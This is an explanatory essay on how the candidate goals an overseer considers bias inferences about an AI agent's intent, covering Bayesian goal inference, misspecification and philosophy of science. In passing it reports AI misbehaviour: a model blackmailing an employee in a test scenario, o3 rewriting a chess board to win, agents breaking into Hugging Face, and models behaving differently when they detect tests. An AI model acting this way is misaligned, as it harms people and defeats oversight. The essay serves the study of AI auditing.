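# How an overseer's choice of candidate goals biases judgements about an AI's intent

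## What it means to test an agent against a list of goals

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to achieve some goal. It may steer a robot, play a video game, or write software for hours unsupervised. People who build or supervise agents want to know what goal a given agent is pursuing, mostly because this helps them predict what it will do in new situations. The overseer is the person, team or other AI that judges the agent's goal from the evidence, and is called an auditor if the inspection is formal.

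Overseers usually list some goals the agent might have, look at what it did, and ask which goal fits. Technical papers call this candidate list the hypothesis space. A goal that the agent has but the list lacks is an unlisted goal. The test cannot return an unlisted goal, though the overseer may sense that something is off. The choice of list therefore matters a good deal, and there is no agreed way to make it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to AI agents at all.

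"Goal" can mean just a compact description that predicts behaviour in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people guess what bears will do as the climate changes, even if nobody knows what goes on in a bear's head. A bad description fails in new situations. One game-playing agent seemed to want the coin at the end of each level, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

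### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse is after when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The run would look the same whether the mouse wanted that piece of cheese, wanted any cheese, wanted to end its hunger, or wanted to stop another mouse from getting there.

An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread. A mouse that wanted cheese should lose interest, while a hungry one should keep running. A situation like this, in which different candidate goals predict different actions, is a discriminating test. But an experimenter will only think of using bread if they already suspect hunger.

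Even knowing an agent's goal would not always be enough to predict its choices, because agents also act on their beliefs. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and is known to aim for the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds and how success is correlated with blood pressure. It then meets patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a single level. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far. Under the first, treatment A would succeed for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. Under the second, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's record fits both models, but it would choose B under the first and A under the second.

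### The missed goal and the false confirmation

Nobody can read a goal directly from a record of behaviour, so overseers compare candidate goals, as people do with each other. Suppose a manager notices that an employee stays at his desk until nine most evenings. She can think of two reasons, overtime pay and hope of promotion. She stops the overtime pay for a month, he keeps staying late, and she concludes that he wants a promotion. He actually stays because the office is warmer than his flat, a reason she hadn't considered.

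She failed to notice a goal that was not on her list (a *missed goal*) and concluded that he has a listed goal which he does not have (a *false confirmation*). Her experiment was sensible, and she was right that money was not the reason. But she counted each evening he spent keeping warm as an evening spent on his career, so when he starts going home at five in April, she decides that he has lost his ambition. The two errors often occur together because the behaviour that an unlisted goal produces still needs an explanation, and an observer attributes it to the closest goal on the list.

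Either error can happen without the other. If his late evenings had followed no pattern she could make sense of, the manager might have stayed undecided, missing the real goal without confirming any other. An observer can also confirm a false goal when the right one is on the list. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who wrongly assumes that this person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk, even though "wanted a drink" was on the list. Both this wrong assumption and a missing goal are forms of *misspecification*, which means that the truth lies outside the assumptions of the model used for inference.

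### Goals and evidence as numbers

To compare goals with behaviour by computer, researchers need to express both in numerical form. They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which gives each situation or action a number. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), for example, a mouse's reward is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation, such as "move towards the smell of cheese four times out of five". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it.

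The comparison itself rests on the *likelihood* of each candidate: how probable the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were the true goal. The overseer also has some opinion before seeing anything, the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability that each candidate has after the evidence:

P(g | b) = P(b | g) × P(g) ÷ [ P(b | g₁) × P(g₁) + … + P(b | gₙ) × P(gₙ) ]

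Here b is the behaviour, g is the candidate being tested, and g₁ to gₙ are all the candidates on the list. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) use this setup in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, where the observer receives a series of observations and "a set of possible goals", and computes a posterior over that set.

Calculating likelihoods also requires an assumption about how well agents pursue their goals. If we assumed that agents never make mistakes, a single wrong turn would rule out a goal. Most work therefore uses a *noisy-rational model*, in which an agent usually takes the action that best serves its goal. The standard version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected reward). When the parameter β (beta) is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. For the mouse with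 rewards of +1 and −1, a β of about 0.69 means it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

An overseer might start with a list of two equally probable candidates, "wants the cheese" (80% of moves towards it) and "wanders at random" (50%). After one move towards the cheese, the posterior for wanting it is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. After five such moves in a row, it is about 91%. The two posteriors always add up to one because the list is closed. A mouse that runs to anything yellow would have made the same five moves, but the calculation leaves out that explanation because it isn't on the list.

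The noise model is also a choice, and a rather crude one, because it treats every mistake as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that agents also fail because planning is hard. In one of their examples, an agent trying to reach a blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door and permanently locks itself out. By modelling agents as planners that can search only a limited amount, they could still infer which gem the agent wanted.

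### How a list gets in when nobody writes one

In the formula the list is in plain view. In most audits nobody writes one down, and it gets in anyway.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the overseer's choice of candidate goals often affects the result through the features, which are measurable quantities that a designer picks. One common method looks for weights on these features that would explain the behaviour. As MacDermott and colleagues note, it can only return a weighted sum of them. If the designer of a driving system codes speed and distance to the next car, the answer will be some mixture of the two, even for a driver who took the coast road for the view. MacDermott and colleagues offer a wider search for cases such as a recommender system that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in what way. Their method considers a whole family of possible reward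 functions, which can be very large but which someone still has to choose.

The situations an overseer sets up limit which goals a test can reveal, just as the list of candidate goals does. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate small text mazes to a goal square. One set of mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs, which would look close to perfect if "reach the square" were the only candidate goal. Yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. This tendency to move towards the key may be only distraction, and calling it a goal would overstate it. But the researchers could see it only because they had thought to put a key there and count. Similarly, auditors who search a language model for a hidden tendency can find it only if the prompts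 they think to try bring it out.

A scenario can also be so narrow that it predetermines the result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which a language model, playing a company's assistant, blackmailed an employee. The experimenters said that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the assigned goal and put the model under strong pressure. An observer therefore learns that the model can blackmail someone, but little about what it would do if it had a decent alternative.

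The answers available to a judge determine which goals are on the list. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), people watched an agent move among keys, doors and gems, and selected the gem or gems it was most likely trying to get. They couldn't answer that it liked collecting keys, but this did no harm because the true goal was always a gem. AI judges work under similar limits. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored whether a model's output agreed with a target sub-goal. The list therefore contained only one goal, and a "no" doesn't show what the output was aimed at. The obvious fix is to add a *catch-all*, a candidate that stands for "none of the listed goals".

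The way a behaviour is defined can bias judgements of intent more than a short list of candidate goals does. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of language models playing chess against a strong chess program, which counted how often the models hacked the game. The study's definition of hacking included moves that were merely unexpected, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The charge holds up anyway for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1. But an odd move from either model may just have been a bad move, which could count as a hack under that definition.

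An overseer who looks inside the model still needs a list of things to look for. Researchers often look inside with probes, small classifiers trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, but they first had to choose those things to look for.

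Investigators of real incidents get their list from their terms of reference. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR then agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, which are listed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One was about the agents' reasoning and how it evolved, which is broad enough to let investigators find any motive. Another, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Answers to those questions would probably have helped distinguish one motive from another.

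The result also depends on how finely the list divides each goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) deals with the reverse case, an AI that has to allow for the goals humans might have, and warns of distortion when some goals come in many more variations than others. If the manager with the late-working employee gives every entry on her list the same prior, "money" and "promotion" start at a half each. If she splits promotion into a better title, a bigger office and a seat in the management meeting, promotion starts at three quarters, even though she has learned nothing new about the employee.

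### Whether there is a goal to find

A sceptic may object that language models have no goals, so a list of candidate goals cannot leave any out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) frames the question as whether models genuinely have beliefs and desires or whether describing them that way is "at best an elaborate metaphor".

Interpretationism, a school of philosophy, makes it fairly easy for a system to count as having intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) states the view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Under this definition, people have intentions but apples don't. MacDermott and colleagues turned a related idea, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a measurement. They measure how much better they can predict an agent's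 actions by assuming it is optimising a given reward function than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always goes scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Each score depends on the reward function, or family of reward functions, that someone supplied.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that if several descriptions predict an agent's behaviour equally well, no objective fact makes one of them its real goal, and the score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. They doubt that examining the system's internals helps. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier that read the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about large language models, since Arghal and colleagues could decode an approximate goal location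 from one. The argument about rival descriptions is harder to dismiss, but it is weakest where the descriptions disagree about some future situation, and those are the cases an overseer worries about.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that language models have no single identity and can take on any number of roles, like an actor who threatens people on stage when playing a gangster but isn't expected to do so afterwards. This adds another candidate to the list, "plays whatever role the prompt specifies", which predicts that the model's behaviour will change when the prompt does. They also describe an experiment in which researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. The researchers took the result as a warning about models that strategically hide their abilities, but they had not ruled out the explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

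## What the arithmetic does when the true goal is missing

Suppose an overseer watches an agent choose 20 times between three rooms, one with a coin, one with an exit and one with a charger. The agent goes to the room with a lamp in it every time, though nobody meant the lamp to be part of the test. The lamp is in the exit room in 12 trials, the coin room in 4 and the charger room in 4, so the agent enters those rooms 12, 4 and 4 times.

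The overseer knows that the agent's battery is full, so she leaves out the charger and lists two goals, "coin" and "exit", with equal priors. She assumes that an agent enters its goal room with probability 0.8 and each other room with probability 0.1. The agent visited the exit room 12 times and other rooms 8 times, so the likelihood of "exit" is 0.8¹² × 0.1⁸. The table shows the results for both goals and for two candidates that she did not list.

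| Candidate | Calculation | Likelihood of the 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp (not listed) | 0.8²⁰ | 0.012 |
| Exit | 0.8¹² × 0.1⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Random choice (not listed) | (1/3)²⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Coin | 0.8⁴ × 0.1¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

"Exit" beats "coin" by 8⁸ to 1, or about 16.8 million to 1, because the agent entered the exit room 8 more times than the coin room and each extra visit multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, which is 8. Had "lamp" been a candidate, it would have beaten "exit" by the same factor, because it explains the 8 visits that "exit" does not. The overseer's arithmetic is correct, but she has wrongly confirmed "exit" at odds of millions to one.

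A more cautious overseer might add "chooses at random" as a catch-all, with a prior of 10%, and split the other 90% equally between "coin" and "exit". This hardly helps. "Exit" still fits about 2.4 times better than random choice, because an agent that follows this lamp ends up in the exit room more often than it would by chance. The posterior for "exit" is therefore about 92%. If the agent had gone to the charger room on just one of those 12 occasions, the posterior would be 57%. "Exit" would still lead "coin" by two million to one, but only because "coin" fits so badly.

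*Laws and Symmetry* (1989), by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, has an example of how much the probability of a hypothesis depends on which rivals are listed. Someone rolls a die of unknown bias four times and gets an ace each time. If the list contains ten possible biases, with the chance of an ace running from 10% to 100% in equal steps, the probability that the die always lands on an ace is 39.5%. If the list contains only two biases, 50% and 100%, the probability after the same four rolls is 94%.

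### Signs of a poor fit, and how they disappear

Under the overseer's assumptions, an agent that wanted the exit would be expected to miss 4 times in 20 trials, but she saw 8 misses. Such an agent would miss at least that often about 3% of the time. The result deserves a second look, but it isn't conclusive, because thirty such tests of agents that wanted the exit would produce about one like it.

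The pattern of the misses is a much better clue. All 8 came in the 8 trials when the lamp was outside the exit room. If misses fell at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 125,970. The agent also picked the wrong room with the lamp in it every time, which has a further chance of 1 in 256. Together, the two chances come to about 1 in 32 million. Anyone who checks enough details of a room will find one that matches the misses by luck, but they would have to check tens of millions to make a match this good likely. However, the overseer can find the pattern only if somebody wrote down where the lamp was.

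If she notices only the number of misses, she has an easy explanation: the agent is clumsier than she thought. Suppose she lowers the assumed reliability from 0.8 to 0.6, with 0.2 for each other room. "Exit" now fits the record about 8 times better than before. She expects 8 misses and has seen 8 misses, so that warning has gone. She didn't have to cheat to get there, either, since 0.6 is the value a computer would pick if she asked it to fit the reliability to the data. "Exit" also moves further ahead of random choice, by 19 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1, and its posterior rises from 92% to 99%. She has explained away evidence against her conclusion and become surer of it as a result. (Some robot designers do the opposite and treat a low fitted reliability as an alarm.)

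Steinhardt and Evans found this problem in an invented case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise, and used a program to estimate how much she cared about finishing. After six days of delay, the program gave a very high probability that she didn't care. When she finished on day nine, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because a large amount of noise could explain both the delay and the finish. Another version of the program allowed for people who put too much weight on the present, and it never gave a high probability that Alice didn't care.

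### Moving the lamp

An overseer who suspects that the agent is seeking the lamp, not the exit, can run 10 more trials with the lamp outside the exit room. She puts it in the coin room for 5 trials and in the charger room for the other 5. An exit-seeker with a reliability of 0.8 should still visit the exit room about 8 times, but this agent makes no visits. The chance of an exit-seeker making no visits is about 1 in 10 million at a reliability of 0.8, and about 1 in 10,000 at 0.6.

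The new trials do not correct an overseer who keeps to her closed list of two goals. "Exit" started these trials with a lead of 8⁸ to 1 over "coin". The 5 visits to the coin room reduce that lead by a factor of 8⁵, which leaves "exit" ahead by 512 to 1. Her posterior for "exit" is still 99.8%, even though she has just watched the agent ignore the exit ten times in a row. If the pattern continued, "coin" would draw level after 16 of the new trials and then overtake "exit", so she would become confident in a different wrong goal.

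The random catch-all does better this time, beating "exit" by about 70,000 to 1 over all 30 trials, because the overseer has removed the overlap between the lamp and the exit that kept "exit" plausible. The label "random" is still wrong, since none of the agent's choices were random, but an overseer who reads it as "none of the above" will at least reconsider the list of goals.

She had to suspect the lamp to design this test, just as the experimenter with the mouse had to suspect hunger. An overseer with no suspicions could still separate the lamp from the exit by shuffling everything movable between trials.

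### Why more data of the same kind makes it worse

More data can make the overseer more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the overseer never moves the lamp on purpose, and its position varies at random from trial to trial, with a 60% chance of the exit room and 20% for each of the others. After 100 trials in those proportions, the data favour "exit" over random choice by 79 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1, and the posterior for "exit" has risen from 92% to 99.7%.

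Statisticians have worked out where a posterior ends up when every candidate is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it eventually concentrates on a limited set of candidates, which depends on the list as well as on the true source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that for a very wide range of models the posterior gathers around the listed candidate closest to the truth, and worked out how fast. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

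D = Σ p(x) × ln[ p(x) ÷ q(x) ]

Here x stands for each thing that can happen (the agent enters the coin, exit or charger room), p(x) is how often it really happens, and q(x) is the probability that the candidate gives it. The divergence is zero if the candidate's probabilities match the real frequencies, and it grows as the candidate's predictions get worse. At a reliability of 0.8, the divergence is 0.105 for "exit", 0.148 for random choice and 0.936 for "coin". On average, each new trial multiplies the odds between two candidates by e raised to the difference in their divergences. The odds of "exit" against random choice therefore grow by only about 4.5% per trial, but this growth compounds.

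For a short list, the result needs little more than independent trials, some prior probability on every candidate and one candidate that is strictly closest. Larger families of candidates need extra conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples of what goes wrong without them. The closest candidate also needs a finite divergence, so it must not assign zero probability to anything that then happens. If the overseer had assumed that agents never miss, the record would have ruled out both of her candidates, and applying Bayes' rule would have meant dividing zero by zero. It would have been useful for her to know that neither candidate fit, but because she allowed for noise, the wrong goal kept a nonzero probability.

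The divergence explains why lowering the reliability to 0.6 worked so well. "Exit" then predicts visits in the true proportions of 60%, 20% and 20%, so its divergence is zero. If the overseer records only which room the agent entered, she would find nothing wrong even after a million trials. If she holds the reliability at 0.8, more data does help her see the misfit. She would expect 20 misses in 100 trials, and 40 would happen by chance only a few times in a million. Those same 100 trials still strengthen the case for "exit" over the other listed goals, even as they show that it fits the data poorly.

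The candidate "closest to the truth" can be nothing like the true goal, because the divergence only compares predictions in the trials that took place. Wanting the exit has nothing in common with following a lamp, and the overseer would have confirmed "coin" if the lamp had stood in the coin room 60% of the time. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal but a few mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily do worse.

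When two candidates tie, the posterior may not settle on either. Berk gave an example in which it never settles, and something similar happens if the lamp stands in the exit room and the coin room equally often. A lead of just three visits for either room gives odds of 512 to 1. Over 100 trials, one room will usually build up a lead of several visits by luck. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on the matching goal until the other room takes the lead, even though neither goal is closer to the truth. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later set out conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

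Strictly following Bayes' rule may not be the best policy for someone whose list of candidate goals could be wrong. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, economists who use Berk's set-up, describe one way a learner can benefit from departing from the rule.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for decades, with theories in place of goals. Scientists and detectives are supposed to reason by *inference to the best explanation*, which means comparing the explanations they have and believing the best one. Van Fraassen objected that they can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe the winner, they must already believe that the truth is probably on the list. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote,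 points out that they would need this prior belief even if the best possible explanation were generally true, because nobody may have thought of that explanation.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very improbable. Jonah Schupbach has argued that the fault in such cases lies in the list, not the inference, much as valid logic can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Dellsén replies that the premises here are all true, since the person did hear scratching and the prank is the best explanation on the list.

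How often a list of candidates leaves out the truth is partly a historical question, and the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford thinks it has happened repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument. The evidence people had for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's and Newton's, also supported the theories that eventually replaced them, which nobody had yet conceived of. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too. Philip Kitcher responded to worries of this general kind by challenging the doubters to produce an actual rival. That seems fair in physics, since a physicist can change her mind when a rival turns up, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who has to decide this week whether to give an agent access to the company's servers.

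In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the risk of an unconceived rival depends heavily on social and historical facts, such as the structure of the scientific community and the time since the theory first appeared. On that view, if physicists have failed for a century to find a rival to a theory, that is some evidence that there isn't one. A list of candidate goals that one team wrote in an afternoon would provide little such evidence, because so few people had looked for alternatives and for so short a time.

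*Is the Best Good Enough?* (Lipton 1993) is the best-known attempt to refute the bad-lot argument. Lipton's sceptic grants that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, but denies that they have any reason to think the truth is among them. On this view, believing the top theory is like believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain. Lipton agrees that a ranking is not enough for practical purposes. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, and hearing that the other drugs are worse doesn't help much.

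But he thinks the sceptic's position undermines itself. Scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept. If those background theories were mostly false, the rankings would be unreliable. But the background theories were once new themselves, and scientists accepted them because they ranked highest at the time. So scientists who rank theories reliably must also often think of true ones.

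Dellsén answers that "reliable" has two meanings. If it means ranking theories correctly by the available evidence, people can do that even with false background beliefs, because the evidence can favour the wrong theory, as it did when geologists had good grounds for rejecting continental drift. If it means always ranking the truer theory higher, Lipton's conclusion follows, but nobody can do that. The overseer's case supports Dellsén, at least for a single list. If she is given "lamp", "exit" and "coin", she will rank them correctly. She needs only a rough idea of how often agents miss, which would not have helped her think of the lamp. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to think of the right answer, and denies only that they could always fail. That is little help to an overseer, who is judging one particular agent.

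Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that people can still use inference to the best explanation, but only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which will usually be late in an inquiry. This rule would probably have worked in the lamp case, since walking through the rooms with a notebook would have put the lamp on the list. It offers less protection against overlooking a goal that is hard to think of.

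### What to put under "something else"

Another of Lipton's arguments leads back to the catch-all. He wrote that a scientist doesn't need to think of every rival, because she can compare a theory with its negation, and one of the two must be true. The overseer could likewise compare "wants the exit" with "doesn't want the exit". Dellsén objects that a bare negation explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "there was a break-in" explains the mess and "there was no break-in" doesn't. The break-in would win by default, and so would any other explanation compared with its negation.

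"Doesn't want the exit" has no definite likelihood. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this problem in a 1962 discussion, reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities add up to one only if the list covers every possibility, and that no list ever does. Savage proposed adding "something else" to the list. Barnard replied that we do not know the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, another statistician, was happy to give the unknown hypotheses a probability of ε and treat all his other figures as conditional on the list. Barnard pointed out that this ε might be anything up to one, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny.

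The lamp example shows how much can depend on Barnard's question. With random choice as the catch-all, the posterior for "exit" after the first 20 trials was 92%. Suppose the overseer had instead kept the catch-all's prior at 10% but let it stand for a hundred different objects that the agent might be following, all equally probable, with the lamp among them. The other ninety-nine objects fit the trials very poorly, but the posterior for "exit" would still fall to about 3 in 100,000. However, she could have written this catch-all only if she had thought that the agent might be following an object. Choosing the prior is also a problem, because people tend to give "all other causes" too little weight.

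Savage admitted that his solution works only for someone who can say in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. He also showed how a question can hide possibilities. "What is the melting point of californium?" seems to call for a number, but californium might turn straight into vapour or behave like glass. "Which room does the agent want?" has the same fault, because this agent doesn't want a room.

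In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) called the likelihood under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because calculating it would require predicting the future of science. He proposed leaving it out and comparing only named theories. This works mathematically, because the catch-all cancels when one posterior is divided by another. But his own historical example shows that the comparison can mislead when a theory is missing from the list. Galileo observed the phases of Venus, which were certain under Copernicus's system and impossible under Ptolemy's. If those are the only two theories listed, the observation decides for Copernicus. But the phases were equally certain under Tycho Brahe's system, in which the other planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth.

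Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all but leave its prior and likelihood in the equations as unknowns. An overseer can therefore calculate the odds between any two listed goals but not the posterior of either. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share, and the odds between the old hypotheses stay the same.

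They illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce that result only about once in 3,000 times, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would turn positive on any dish, so they fit her results 3,125 times better than the careless kitchen does. She can notice that both of her original hypotheses fit badly without including a catch-all hypothesis. Testing a sixth dish with the same strips wouldn't help, because contaminated strips would turn positive again, so she needs new ones.

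## What has been proved about inferring goals from behaviour

An overseer who has missed one goal may try to include every possible goal next time. In a small world, she can do this by describing the world in enough detail to include things like the lamp, then treating every possible reward function as a candidate. The true goal is then certain to be on her list, but a great many other candidates will fit the agent's behaviour exactly as well.

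### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an agent's behaviour may not identify its goal. The first, *representational* ambiguity, comes mostly from the choice of units. Suppose four rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent. Subtracting 1 from each value and dividing the result by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent with either set of values would make the same choices in every possible building. No test can distinguish the two sets, but none is needed because they amount to the same goal.

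Amin and Singh consider an agent that values everything equally. It has no reason to prefer any action, so it might do anything. Any observed behaviour is therefore consistent with indifference, and more tests can't rule it out. In practice, observers assume that the agent wants something.

The second kind, *experimental* ambiguity, comes from goals that differ only in situations the overseer hasn't seen. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. The overseer can't tell these goals apart in the first maze, but can by moving the walls. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it heads for y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it values y.

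New tests can remove this kind of ambiguity, and an overseer who can rearrange the world at will needs only a few. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each round, until she finds its most and least favourite. She then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that yields one of those two. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of yielding the favourite, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the least favourite to 1 for the favourite. Each experiment can test many states at once, so in a world of 1,000 states about 27 experiments would determine every value to within 0.01.

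Real overseers have less power over the agent's environment. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. It worked better to use a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

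These results assume that the agent acts perfectly and has the same goal in every test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that may behave differently when they detect a test. The results of a finite set of tests can then fit several underlying goals, and more tests that the model recognises would not distinguish between them.

### Goals and ways of planning

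A bigger problem appears when the agent is not assumed to act perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

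The table applies their argument to the mouse that runs to the cheese.

| What the mouse values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Getting cheese | Picks the actions that serve its values best |
| Avoiding cheese | Picks the actions that serve its values worst |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever it values |
| Each move it makes, for its own sake | Picks the most rewarding next move |
| Avoiding each of those moves | Picks the least rewarding next move |

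All five explanations predict the same moves in every maze, so replacing the cheese with bread can't distinguish between them, though it could distinguish a taste for cheese from hunger. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it would provide no new information.

Simplicity is a poor reason for choosing the first explanation over the rest, although most people would call it the simplest and the others silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out the behaviour, since one can run the planner on the reward. Once a program has the behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into any of the last three rows of the table, so those rows are at most slightly longer than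 the shortest explanation that fits. The mouse that hates cheese and plans backwards needs only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

Even a slightly longer explanation can be much less probable, though. A common way of turning program lengths into prior probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation ten bits longer starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. A strict Bayesian might therefore still favour the explanation that the mouse likes cheese. To rule this out for humans, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a person is much longer than the silly ones. For instance, it would have to cover why an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the sensible explanation needs information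 that isn't in the behaviour.

They call this last step a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a mouse, whose behaviour may have a very short sensible explanation. Even for a mouse, though, the preference for the sensible explanation depends on the prior and the programming language, and no observed behaviour could strengthen it.

People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't have come from observation alone. The noisy-rational model makes one such assumption, that β is never negative. A mouse that hates cheese and has a β of −0.69 would move towards it 80% of the time, exactly like a mouse that likes cheese and has a β of 0.69.

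### Which mistakes about the agent do harm

An overseer has to assume something about how the agent plans, and her assumption may be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how much error is tolerable for three common assumptions. It imagines an overseer with unlimited data who considers every reward function and picks one that, according to her model of the agent, reproduces the behaviour exactly. Her model is robust to an error if every reward function she could pick this way is equivalent to the true one. Under the lenient standard of equivalence, the two reward functions must have the same best policies, and under the strict one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

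An overseer who assumes that the agent acts perfectly has no margin for error under either standard. The noisy-rational model is much more robust. Under the lenient standard, it tolerates any agent that takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. This includes an agent that takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, even though the exponential formula doesn't predict that behaviour. Under the strict standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. The third model assumes that the agent values varied choices as well as reward. Under the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong weight on variety. Skalse and Abate place its robustness between that of the other two.

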